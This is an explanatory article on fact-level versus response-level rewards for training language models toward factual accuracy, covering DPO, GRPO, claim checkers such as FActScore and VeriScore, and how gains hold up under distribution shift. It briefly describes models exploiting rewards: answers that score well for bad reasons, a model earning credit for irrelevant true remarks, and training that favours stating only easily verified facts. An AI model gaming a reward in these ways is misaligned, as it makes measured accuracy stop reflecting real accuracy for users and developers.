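# Fact-level and response-level rewards for factual accuracy under distribution shift

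## The two kinds of reward and what it means to hold up under shift

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which developers adjust its parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. These models often state falsehoods as confidently as truths, a failure researchers call hallucination. One remedy is to train the model further with a reward for accuracy. A fact-level reward is based on true-or-false verdicts about single claims or sentences in an answer, while a response-level reward gives one verdict or score to the whole answer. Either may help on questions like those in the training set, but people ask these models about nearly everything, so it also matters whether the improvement carries over to other questions.

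### Training after pre-training

Pre-training alone does not favour accuracy. It measures how well a model predicts the wording of a text, so it rewards truth only to the extent that the text is true. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always answers "idk, probably Paris?" is right, but its pre-training error is very large if the text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many cities, including wrong ones, has a much smaller error.

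Developers therefore add a stage of post-training. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) calls this stage a standard component of model development. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual recipe, which has three phases. Developers first train the model to imitate a set of good answers. They then sample two of its answers to each of a set of questions. The two answers differ because the model draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities. A judge marks one answer as better, which makes the two a preference pair. Developers use many such pairs to train a second network, the reward model, to score any answer. Finally, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model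 towards answers that score well.

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, divides the sources of reward into human feedback, which is costly, and automated feedback, which includes other language models, fixed rules, software tools and reference works such as Wikipedia. Rewards for factual accuracy are mostly automated, because checking a long answer by hand takes many minutes.

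A model that chases a reward without restraint will find answers that score well for bad reasons. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is an answer sampled from $\pi_\theta$, the model in training, and $r$ is the reward. The model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from producing only a few high-scoring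 answers.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. For any reward $r$, the best model under the objective has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. One can read that equation backwards and recover the reward from the model, as $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ plus a term that depends only on the question. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so the extra term cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is a loss, a quantity that training makes as small as it can:

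$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$ (the winner) and the other is $y_l$ (the loser). The log-ratio $h(y)$ compares an answer's probability under the model in training with its probability under the starting model, and is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios into a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the model's estimated probability that $y_w$ is preferred to $y_l$. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all preference pairs. As before, $\beta$ controls how far the model may move.

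At the start of training, both log-ratios are 0, so their difference is 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the winner's log-ratio to 5 and lowers the loser's to −5, the difference becomes 10. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 1, $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. Each training step pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, most strongly for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. But the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so log-ratios of −5 and −15 would give the same loss, even though both answers would be less likely than before training.

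DPO in this form is offline training because the pairs exist before training begins. In online training, the model produces new answers as it learns. A common online method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one question and scores each. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and usually divides by the spread of the scores. The result is the answer's advantage, which is positive for answers that score above the average and negative for those below it. Training raises or lowers the probability of each answer's tokens in proportion to its advantage.

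### Three choices inside a fact-level reward

None of the machinery above settles what the judge looks at. For factual accuracy the common measure is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, define it for an answer $y$ with a set of claims $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}\big[C \text{ supports } a\big]$$

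The bracketed term equals 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise. A claim is a short statement carrying one piece of information, and it counts as supported if a chosen source backs it, whether or not the source is correct. A model's score is the average of $f(y)$ over the questions it answers. The definition gives every claim equal weight and assumes that people would agree on whether the source supports a claim and that the source does not contradict itself. It measures precision but not recall, so an answer containing a single supported claim and nothing else scores 100 per cent.

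A model asked for a short biography of Marie Curie might give either of two four-sentence answers. Answer A says that she was born in Warsaw, shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics, won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and died in 1944. Only the date of death is wrong, since she died in 1934. Answer B says that she was born in Paris, discovered radium with her husband, won a single Nobel Prize, and died in 1950. Only the sentence about radium is true. If each sentence counts as one claim, A has a factual precision of 0.75 and B has 0.25.

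To turn this into training, a developer has to make three choices, and the phrase "fact-level" tends to run them together.

The unit of judgement is what the checker looks at when it gives a verdict. It may be a claim, a sentence or the whole answer. The difference between a sentence and a claim is real: "Curie was born in Warsaw in 1868" has the city right and the year wrong, and a checker that must pass or fail the sentence loses one of those facts. At the coarse end, *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) attaches a single true-or-false label to each answer in an ordinary preference pair. That is a judgement about factuality, and no claim enters into it. (How a checker extracts claims and finds evidence for them is a subject of its own.)

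The next choice is the rule that combines many verdicts into a score. Plain precision, the fraction of claims that are supported, puts A well ahead of B. An all-or-nothing rule gives both answers zero because each contains an error. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its own method with rewards of both kinds, continuous and binary. Other rules include further qualities. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) sums three terms: the number of supported claims $F$ divided by the total number of claims plus one, a bonus that grows with the logarithm of $1+F$, and a bonus if a language model judges the answer better than the starting model's own. Adding one to the denominator avoids division by zero and, among fully accurate answers, favors those with more claims. An answer consisting of one true claim earns 0.5 on the first term and one consisting of fifty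 earns 0.98, whereas plain precision would score them equally.

The unit of credit is the stretch of text whose probability the training step raises or lowers. Here the mathematics of DPO matters. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, point out that the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its sentences, each given what came before. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

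$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i\mid x, s_{<i})}$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th of the answer's $N$ sentences, and $s_{<i}$ is the text before it. All the terms for the preferred answer enter the loss with the same sign. With Curie's two biographies as the pair, a DPO step pushes up the probability of the sentence giving her death as 1944, because it is in the preferred answer, and pushes down the probability of the true sentence about radium, because it is in the other one. Even if a checker judged every claim correctly, the update has the wrong sign for two of the eight sentences.

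GRPO has the same property. Suppose the model also wrote two biographies with a precision of 0.5 each. The group's average is 0.5, A's advantage is about 1.4 and B's is about −1.4. Every token of A, including the wrong date, receives the advantage of 1.4. *AnchorCredit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a related setting, where a model predicts several attributes of a product, such as its weight, its dimensions and whether it folds. Although a program scores each attribute separately, the sum of the scores determines the credit for the whole response, so a correct attribute can receive less credit because others are wrong.

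Some methods go further and assign credit to individual sentences or tokens. Gu and colleagues keep the DPO loss but omit from its sum the false sentences in the preferred answer and the true sentences in the rejected one. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces each claim in a model's written reasoning to the tokens that expressed it and adjusts their advantage according to the claim's verdict. *FactAlign* (2024) combines a loss for the whole answer with another for its sentences.

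| Work | Unit of judgement | How verdicts combine | Unit of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* | Whole answer | One binary label, alongside a general preference | Whole answer |
| Tian and colleagues | Claim | Average over claims; the higher average wins the pair | Whole answer |
| Chen and colleagues (online version) | Claim, plus a comparison of whole answers | Precision, detail and relevance in one sum | Whole answer |
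| Gu and colleagues | Sentence | Share of true sentences decides the pair | True sentences of the winner, false sentences of the loser |
| Xie and colleagues | Claim | Average over claims, added to scores for format and final answer | Tokens that express a claim; other tokens share the answer's credit |

The two terms overlap for methods in the middle of the table. Tian and colleagues build their signal from verdicts on single claims, which makes it a fact-level reward, but they then rank each answer as a whole, which makes it a response-level reward too. Much of the work on factual accuracy combines the two levels in this way.

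The question of which reward holds up better combines two questions. The first is whether a reward based on fact-checking beats one based on general preference. A fair test would credit whole answers in both arms and change only the rule that picks the winner. The second is whether finer credit helps once the reward is based on fact-checking. That test would keep the questions, answers and verdicts fixed and change only which words the update applies to. An experiment that compares claim-by-claim credit with ordinary human preference changes both the basis of the reward and the fineness of the credit, so a win would not show which change caused it.

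Another way to target individual facts is to shorten the answer. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) take a single claim from a biography, ask the model whether it is true, and pair two contradictory replies. Training still assigns credit to a whole reply, but each reply concerns only one fact. The method also adds a new question format to training, which matters for any test on unfamiliar formats.

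### What can change between training and use

Distribution shift is a difference between the questions a model is trained on and those it is asked in testing or use. Researchers call test questions in-domain if they resemble the training questions and out-of-domain if they do not. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, if a model is trained on a biography of Tom Cruise, a biography of Tom Hanks is in-domain, while a question about the Panama Canal is out-of-domain.

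The most obvious change is in subject, as when a model trained on the lives of celebrities has to explain a disease. The question format can also change while the subject stays the same. Yuan and colleagues' out-of-domain tests include questions that call for a phrase as the answer and questions with a false premise, such as why Albert Einstein received the "1922" Nobel Prize in Physics (he received the 1921 prize). A false premise also changes what counts as a good answer, because the model has to reject part of the question. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) isolates format more cleanly by comparing short and long answers about the same facts.

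Answer length should be considered separately from subject and format, since a request for two paragraphs and a request for two pages can share both. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider three ways length could affect precision. Early errors may lead to later ones, a long preceding text may itself cause errors, or the model may run out of facts it knows well and move on to those it knows poorly. If the last explanation is right, a reward that taught the model to stop early would appear to work well, but the answers would leave out some information.

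The obscurity of the facts can change too. Min and colleagues group the people in their biography test by how often each appears in pre-training text, and they also group claims by their position in the answer. Unlike the other shifts, a shift to more obscure facts can include facts the model never learned. A reward that brings out existing knowledge can't help with those, and the best available behaviour may be abstention (answering "I don't know").

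Real test sets usually mix these changes. Going from celebrity biographies to one-phrase questions about miscellaneous topics changes subject, format and length together, so we can't tell from a poor score which change caused it. Papers also define "in-domain" differently. Yuan and colleagues treat biographies as in-domain, while Gu and colleagues treat them as out-of-domain, and even the in-domain test in Gu and colleagues' paper uses topics absent from the training questions. An "out-of-domain" gain in one paper may therefore involve a smaller shift from the training data than an "in-domain" gain in another.

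"Distribution shift" often also refers to a separate mismatch that arises in offline training, where the preference pairs come from an earlier model. As training changes how the current model writes, the pairs no longer show the answers it would give. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents this as the main limitation of standard DPO. Its remedy is online DPO, which samples several answers from the current model at every step, scores them, pairs the best with the worst and applies the usual loss. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a less demanding compromise, in which developers generate one batch of answers from the current model or a recent version of it before training starts or resumes.

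The guide lists freedom from "distribution shift" among the benefits of online DPO, meaning that the training answers are updated as the model changes. The developers still choose the questions, so a model trained on fresh answers about film stars may not get its first question about kidney disease until after release. Fresh answers might indirectly help it with that question, but this needs testing. If one team trains a fact-level reward online and another trains a response-level reward offline, comparing them also confounds the type of reward with the freshness of the data.

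### Two ways to be robust

Suppose two methods start from the same model, and both are more accurate afterwards. "Robust" could mean that a method has the higher out-of-domain score. It could also mean that a method keeps more of its benefit on leaving the training domain. Retained gain measures the second property:

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{\text{out-of-domain score after training} - \text{out-of-domain score before}}{\text{in-domain score after training} - \text{in-domain score before}}$$

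A value of 1 means the whole improvement carried over, and 0 means none of it did. If the in-domain score rose, a negative value means training made the model worse outside that domain. The numbers below are invented and show factual precision in per cent.

| | In-domain score | Out-of-domain score | In-domain gain | Out-of-domain gain | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50 | 40 | – | – | – |
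| Method P | 70 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Method Q | 60 | 48 | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |

P has the higher absolute out-of-domain score, 50 to 48, but Q has the higher retained gain, 0.8 to 0.5. Other things being equal, P is the better model to release for out-of-domain questions. Someone studying which kind of training teaches more general habits has reason to look at Q, and to ask how it would perform with stronger training.

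*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) had already distinguished high accuracy under shift from a small loss of accuracy. It gives the hypothetical example of two image classifiers, one falling from 80 to 75 per cent accuracy under shift and the other from 90 to 76. The second is still more accurate on the shifted test, but it has lost 14 points compared with the first's 5. The paper therefore measures how far a model's accuracy under shift exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict, based on a curve fitted to many models. It calls this effective robustness. It also measures relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention produces, because a method could beat the curve while making the model worse on both tests. Comparisons of factuality training rarely include the dozens of models needed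 to fit such a curve, which is a practical reason for using a ratio against the starting model instead.

Karouzos and colleagues instead report a generalization gap, which is the score in the training domain minus the score in the new one. In the invented table, the gap is 20 points for P, 12 for Q and 10 for the starting model. By this measure, the starting model would count as the most robust of the three, even though it received none of the training. A gap measured after training reflects both the effect of the training and how hard the two tests already were.

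*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Transferability Index, the nearest precedent for retained gain. The index divides the relative gain on other kinds of task by the relative gain on mathematics, the domain of training. Each relative gain is a fraction of the starting score, averaged over a group of tests. P gains 40 per cent of its starting score in domain and 25 per cent out of domain, so it retains 0.63. Q gains 20 per cent in both, so it retains exactly 1. P and Q rank in the same order as in the table, but the figures are not interchangeable with those in the table, and relative gains make a method look better on tests where the starting model did badly.

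Any such ratio is unreliable when the in-domain gain is small. A method that moved the in-domain score from 50 to 51 and the out-of-domain score from 40 to 43 would have a retained gain of 3, most of which could be noise. A method that lost 2 points in-domain and 4 out-of-domain would have a retained gain of 2, which looks good even though both scores fell. Even in the table, the ranking by ratio could reverse if each gain were uncertain by 2 points either way, because P's retained gain could then be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.67 and Q's from 0.5 to 1.25.

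## Labelling answers by claim and as a whole

Every reward for accuracy is based on labels, and training needs thousands of labelled answers. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have people check the facts in one short biography, so developers mostly use software instead. The software's verdicts then become part of the reward, and the model learns from the wrong ones as readily as from the correct ones.

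### Checking a biography claim by claim

Suppose a model writes this about an invented botanist:

> Ines Varga was a Hungarian botanist, born in Szeged in 1902. She described eleven species of moss and later directed the city's botanical garden. Her patience was legendary.

A claim checker first asks a language model to split the text into claims. A fine split gives seven: Varga was Hungarian, she was a botanist, she was born in Szeged, she was born in 1902, she described eleven species of moss, she directed the city's botanical garden, and her patience was legendary. Splitting matters because many sentences are only partly right. In Min and colleagues' data, 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Checking smaller units also avoids the need for a "partly supported" label, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of their method, calls subjective.

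The checker then makes each claim self-contained so that it works as a search query. In "She described eleven species of moss", it replaces "she" with "Ines Varga". It also replaces "the city's botanical garden" with "the botanical garden in Szeged".

Next it looks for evidence. Say the search returns an encyclopedia entry that describes Varga as a Hungarian botanist born in Szeged in 1904 and lists her years as director of the garden. Her work on mosses appears only in an old journal that is not online.

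The checker finds that the entry supports four claims (nationality, profession, birthplace and directorship) and contradicts the year. The entry does not mention the mosses, and no source could settle whether her patience was legendary. Many checkers have only two labels, so they mark these last three claims as "unsupported".

Finally, the checker divides the number of supported claims by the total, which gives a factual precision of 4/7, or 0.57. If the journal had been online, a fifth claim would have been supported and the same answer would have scored 0.71.

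### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

This work mostly uses three checkers, which carry out these steps differently. FActScore, from Min and colleagues, splits each sentence into claims separately and leaves pronouns as they are. The pronouns do little harm because FActScore searches only the Wikipedia page of the person in question. It retrieves five passages and uses a language model to label the claim true or false.

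Wei and colleagues built SAFE in 2024 for a wider range of subjects. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) report in *VERISCORE* that SAFE reuses FActScore's splitting instructions almost unchanged and adds two steps, in which a language model rewrites vague claims and then decides whether each claim is relevant enough to check. SAFE looks for evidence with Google Search. When Song and colleagues ran its extraction steps on five texts, the relevance step discarded 11 per cent of 211 claims, and more than half of those discarded were relevant.

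Song and colleagues' own checker, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. The extraction model is given up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can resolve pronouns such as "she". In the Varga biography, it would drop the remark about patience and might keep four claims: she was a Hungarian botanist, she was born in Szeged in 1902, she described eleven mosses, and she directed the garden. A claim passes only if the evidence supports every part of it, so the claim about her birth fails because the year is wrong, even though the birthplace is correct. Two of the four claims would pass, giving a precision of 0.5 instead of 0.57 for the same text and evidence.

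Annotators preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93 per cent of 360 judgements. They were asked to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce, so the result shows that the extraction works as intended, but not that the final scores are more accurate. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor, builds on VeriScore because VeriScore suits more kinds of text.

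| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | Everything in the text | Everything, then a relevance filter | Verifiable claims only |
| Vague references | Left as they are | Rewritten in a separate step | Resolved during extraction |
| Evidence | The subject's Wikipedia page | Google Search | Up to ten Google results per claim |
| Recall | Not measured | F1@K | F1@K, with K set for each domain |

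F1@K is a response to the weakness of plain precision, which a model can maximize by stating one safe fact. If an answer has $|A|$ claims, of which $S$ are supported, then

$$P=\frac{S}{|A|},\qquad R_K=\min\!\Big(1,\frac{S}{K}\Big),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

The score is 0 if $S$ is 0. $K$ is the number of supported claims that counts as a full answer. It is a substitute for true recall, since nobody has a list of everything a good answer should contain. VeriScore counts four claims in the Varga biography, two of them supported. The biography therefore scores 0.67 with $K=2$ and 0.13 with $K=26$, the value Song and colleagues used for biographies.

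Papers choose $K$ in different ways. Song and colleagues take the median number of claims that all the tested models produced in a domain, which gave 26 for biographies and 11 for everyday chatbot requests. *Only Say What You Know* takes the median number of supported claims instead. *FactAlign* sets $K$ at 100, and its formula for recall counts every claim in the answer, including unsupported ones. Song and colleagues concede that the measure favours long answers, because a brief reply to a simple question scores lower if other models padded theirs.

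### Labelling the whole answer

Labelling an answer as a whole doesn't require splitting it into claims. The oldest way to get such a label is to ask people which of two answers they prefer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* shows how this can favor a wrong answer, using a question about the capital of Australia. An annotator may prefer a confident but wrong sentence about Sydney, the country's largest and most iconic city, to the bare reply "Canberra" because it reads better. The preference label does not separately record the error.

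*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested this by instructing models to write more or less assertively, then comparing the errors that crowdworkers marked with those that experts marked. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general. They also reported more factual errors in the unassertive answers than in ordinary ones, while the experts found fewer. The unassertive models refused to answer 24 per cent of the time, up from 3.5 per cent, so some of the drop that experts saw may come from answers that contained very little. Even so, a reward built on the crowdworkers' labels would favour an assertive tone over accuracy.

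Labelling with a language model instead of a person is cheap but leaves much of the problem in place. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) had a model rate answers for overall quality from 0 to 10. In one example they examined, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1, because the judge gave more weight to detail. That is only one example, but training on this judge's ratings also increased the share of false claims in long answers.

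Developers can ask the judge about accuracy alone, as *Reducing Hallucinations* does to get its true-or-false labels. But a judge that looks nothing up has to rely on memory. Min and colleagues tested how well this works for single claims. ChatGPT estimated the factual precision of another model's biographies at 82 per cent without retrieved passages and 48 per cent with them. Human checkers had found 42 per cent. Judging from memory can also introduce stereotypes. Several of the human checkers accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh was Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect.

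In the remaining method, the judge sees evidence but still gives one verdict on the whole answer. For each training question, Chen, Asai and colleagues collect up to ten web pages in advance. A language model then checks the answer for contradictions with the most relevant extracts. The answer gets a reward of 1 if there are none and 0 otherwise. Since the model reads the evidence once instead of once per claim, training runs two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

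The Varga biography would score 0 because of the wrong birth year. With the year corrected, it would score 1, even though nothing confirms the claim about eleven mosses. A version with ten false dates would also score 0. If the search had missed the encyclopedia entry, the wrong year would have passed too. When evidence is missing, then, a claim checker rejects true statements, while a contradiction check accepts false ones.

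### Where the labels break down

Missing evidence is common. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims from many kinds of text with search results. The results supported 55 per cent of the claims and contradicted 2.8 per cent. The annotators could not tell for the other 42 per cent. Song and colleagues then checked 15 of the undecided claims again by reading the full web pages and running more searches. They confirmed one and found weak evidence against another. VeriScore labels all these undecided claims "unsupported", so most of the claims it rejects are unproven, and some are surely true.

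The problem is worse for lesser-known people. In Min and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80 per cent for the best-known people to 16 per cent for the least known. Most of that drop probably reflects real errors, but some of it comes from gaps in Wikipedia. When the researchers searched the wider web for 30 unsupported claims about little-known people, they found support for three. Their best checker also made mistakes, and in 70 per cent of a sample of 30, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way. Checking some claims, such as whether an actor appeared in a given film, requires a whole page.

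Claims also become harder to check outside biographies. Song and colleagues found that claims in FActScore's biographies average 7 words, compared with 12 in answers to general "explain this" questions. One of their examples is the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation. A search can confirm the victory and the reputation without confirming that one led to the other.

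Extraction can also fail on text it was not designed for. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, applied FActScore and VeriScore to answers to patients' questions, which are full of advice, sympathy and conditions. One sentence said that the doctor might suggest a specialist *if* the patient's tests were rare, and FActScore extracted the claim "The tests are rare". On three answers annotated by hand, only 14 of FActScore's 75 claims (18.7 per cent) were valid, compared with nine of VeriScore's ten. But VeriScore found nothing to check in 14.67 per cent of answers adapted from doctors' replies and in 53.69 per cent of answers from a public question site. The hand-checked sample is tiny, but the percentages of answers with nothing to check come from hundreds of answers in one set and thousands in the other.

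These faults change the scores greatly. Checked against the same medical library, the same doctor-based answers scored 45 per cent when FActScore extracted the claims and 65 per cent when VeriScore did. With new extraction instructions that Huang and colleagues wrote for medical text, the answers still scored 63 per cent against the library, compared with 93 per cent against the doctors' original replies. The 93 per cent is somewhat inflated, because remarks such as "I spoke with your doctor" count as supported if the original contains them. Still, Huang and colleagues identify a lack of relevant passages as the main reason the checker marked true claims false. The checker could also pass a claim too easily if it had lost its conditions and so matched many passages.

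An accurate average can hide these errors. Min and colleagues report that FActScore's automatic version comes within 2 points of the human score, but that is the error in a model's average, where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. Of two versions tested on ChatGPT's biographies, one missed the human average by 0.4 points and the other by 6.8. Yet the second was better at identifying individual unsupported claims, with an F1 score of 80 against 71 (F1 here combines the share of unsupported claims it caught with the share of its rejections that were right). The first is better for ranking models, but the second is probably better for a reward that acts on individual verdicts, even though its errors lean towards accepting false claims.

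### An audit of the measurements

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent test of these labels. The researchers retrained five factuality methods and compared them with an untrained model. To find out how far they could trust their scores, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims that VeriScore had already judged, without seeing its verdicts.

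VeriScore's labels matched the annotators' on 84 per cent of the claims on which the two annotators agreed. The annotators confirmed 97 per cent of its acceptances but only 65 per cent of its rejections. They also judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims.

The annotators used only the evidence in front of them and counted "cannot tell" as unsupported. The mistaken rejections were therefore of claims that the search results did support. Rejecting a true claim that had no evidence counted as correct, so the share of rejected claims that are true may be higher than the share marked as mistaken rejections. As a rough illustration, suppose VeriScore accepts 40 of 100 claims. At the audit's rates, the evidence supports about 39 of those 40 and 21 of the other 60, or about 60 in total. The two annotators agreed on only 78 per cent of claims. The sample also contained equal numbers of accepted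 and rejected claims, so 84 per cent is not VeriScore's accuracy on ordinary answers.

Changing the source of evidence had a larger effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search, precision fell by about twenty points for every model that wrote full answers, from 35 to 14 per cent for the untrained model. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported, and two trained models moved from below the untrained one to above it. Some of the fall may be due to the search method, which matched claims to 25-word snippets of the article. *FactAlign*, by contrast, searched all of Wikipedia and reports that replacing Google with Wikipedia made very little difference. Its evidence is a high correlation between the two sets of counts, but counts can correlate well even if one source consistently supports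 fewer claims.

VeriScore gives credit for any supported claim, even one that does not answer the question. One model, asked about a garden designer it could not identify, wrote that garden designers consider the climate and the soil, and received credit for each remark. When a language model filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more varied factual requests. The true effect is probably smaller, since the annotators agreed with only 55 per cent of the filter's removals.

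The recall setting, $K$, changed scores even when the answers stayed the same. $K$ is a median over the tested models, so it depends on which models are in the test. Across the groups of models that Amatya and colleagues scored, $K$ for biographies ranged from 5 to 29, and the untrained model's F1@K fell from 0.44 to 0.33 as $K$ rose. Adding a single model to the final group raised $K$ from 20 to 23 and made the study's one genuine significant gain disappear. Two runs of the claim extractor on the same answers gave identical lists of claims less than half the time. The researchers report that the choice of evidence, recall setting or judge changed the results more than any of the five training methods did.

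### What these errors do to a reward

A checker that marked every answer down equally would do no harm, because DPO uses only which answer is better and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. But the errors described above fall on true facts that are hard to look up, so some answers are marked down more than others.

Suppose one biography of Varga states four documented facts, and another states the same four and adds her discovery of eleven mosses, which is true but has no supporting evidence. Precision is 1 for the first and 0.8 for the second, so training favours the answer that omits the discovery. F1@K doesn't correct this, because a claim without evidence adds nothing to recall. Such pairs may be rare in well-documented domains but could be common in specialized ones, where the model would learn to state only widely documented facts.

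The harm from a checker's mistakes also depends on whether training scores whole answers or individual statements. When a developer ranks whole answers, a few wrong verdicts may cancel out or leave the order unchanged. A method that lowers the probability of each rejected statement acts on every wrong rejection. If its checker performed as VeriScore did in the audit, the evidence would support about a third of the statements it penalized.

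A contradiction check causes fewer problems when there is no useful evidence. Every answer passes, so every advantage in the group is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Patchy evidence is more troublesome because false details go unpunished when the documents don't cover them. Chen, Asai and colleagues discard questions with fewer than three retrieved documents, which makes the labels more reliable but keeps the least documented subjects out of training. Preference labels from people or from a judge without sources have no such safeguard. When the rater has little knowledge of a subject, the verdict is likely to depend more on how confident and polished the answer sounds.

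Label errors also distort the measurement of robustness. Let $p$ be the true share of correct claims, $c$ the share of correct claims that the checker accepts, and $f$ the share of false claims that it accepts. The measured precision is $m = cp + f(1-p)$. If training changes $p$ and leaves the checker's error rates alone, then

$$\Delta m = (c-f)\,\Delta p$$

Suppose training raises true precision by 10 points both in and out of domain, so the true retained gain is 1. If the checker accepts 90 per cent of correct claims in domain, 50 per cent out of domain and 5 per cent of false claims in both, the measured gains are 8.5 and 4.5 points. The retained gain then appears to be 0.53, entirely because the checker accepts a smaller share of correct claims out of domain. Conversely, if training steers a model towards facts that are easy to look up, $c$ rises and the measured score improves even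 if the answers are no more accurate than before.

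## Why credit for single facts might transfer better, and why it might not

Giving each fact its own reward stops training from raising the probability of a false sentence just because it appears in a good answer. The benefit depends on how often the labels for individual facts are correct.

### Counting the misdirected sentences

Suppose the preferred answer to a question has eight true sentences and two false ones, and the other answer has five of each. Whole-answer DPO raises the probability of the two false sentences and lowers the probability of the five true ones, so 7 of the 20 sentences (35 per cent) are pushed in the wrong direction.

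With perfect labels, Gu and colleagues' masking drops those seven sentences, and the remaining 13 (8 + 5) all move in the right direction.

Suppose instead that the checker gets each label wrong with probability $e$. In the preferred answer it then keeps an average of $8(1-e)$ true sentences and lets in $2e$ false ones. In the other answer it keeps $5(1-e)$ false sentences and lets in $5e$ true ones. Dividing the misdirected sentences by all the sentences kept gives

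$$\frac{2e+5e}{8(1-e)+2e+5(1-e)+5e}=\frac{7e}{13-6e}$$

| Training | Label error | Sentences trained on | Moving the wrong way | Share wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | – | 20 | 7 | 35% | 6 |
| Masked | 0% | 13 | 0 | 0% | 13 |
| Masked | 10% | 12.4 | 0.7 | 6% | 11 |
| Masked | 35% | 10.9 | 2.45 | 22% | 6 |
| Masked | 50% (coin tosses) | 10 | 3.5 | 35% | 3 |

Masking produces a smaller share of misdirected sentences as long as the labels are better than chance. But masking with bad labels also discards useful sentences. If we subtract the sentences moving the wrong way from those moving the right way, masking's advantage disappears at a label error of 35 per cent, which equals the share of misleading sentences in the original pair.

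The calculation assumes that the better answer always wins the pair, but in practice the winner is often chosen using the same labels. At a label error of 35 per cent, these two answers would be ranked in the wrong order about a quarter of the time, and whole-answer training would then move 13 of the 20 sentences the wrong way. The calculation also treats both kinds of label error as equally likely, whereas real checkers mostly err by rejecting true claims. At the rates in the earlier illustration based on Amatya and colleagues' audit (65 per cent of true claims accepted and 2.5 per cent of false ones), about 15 per cent of the masked training would go the wrong way, nearly all of it on true sentences in the rejected answer.

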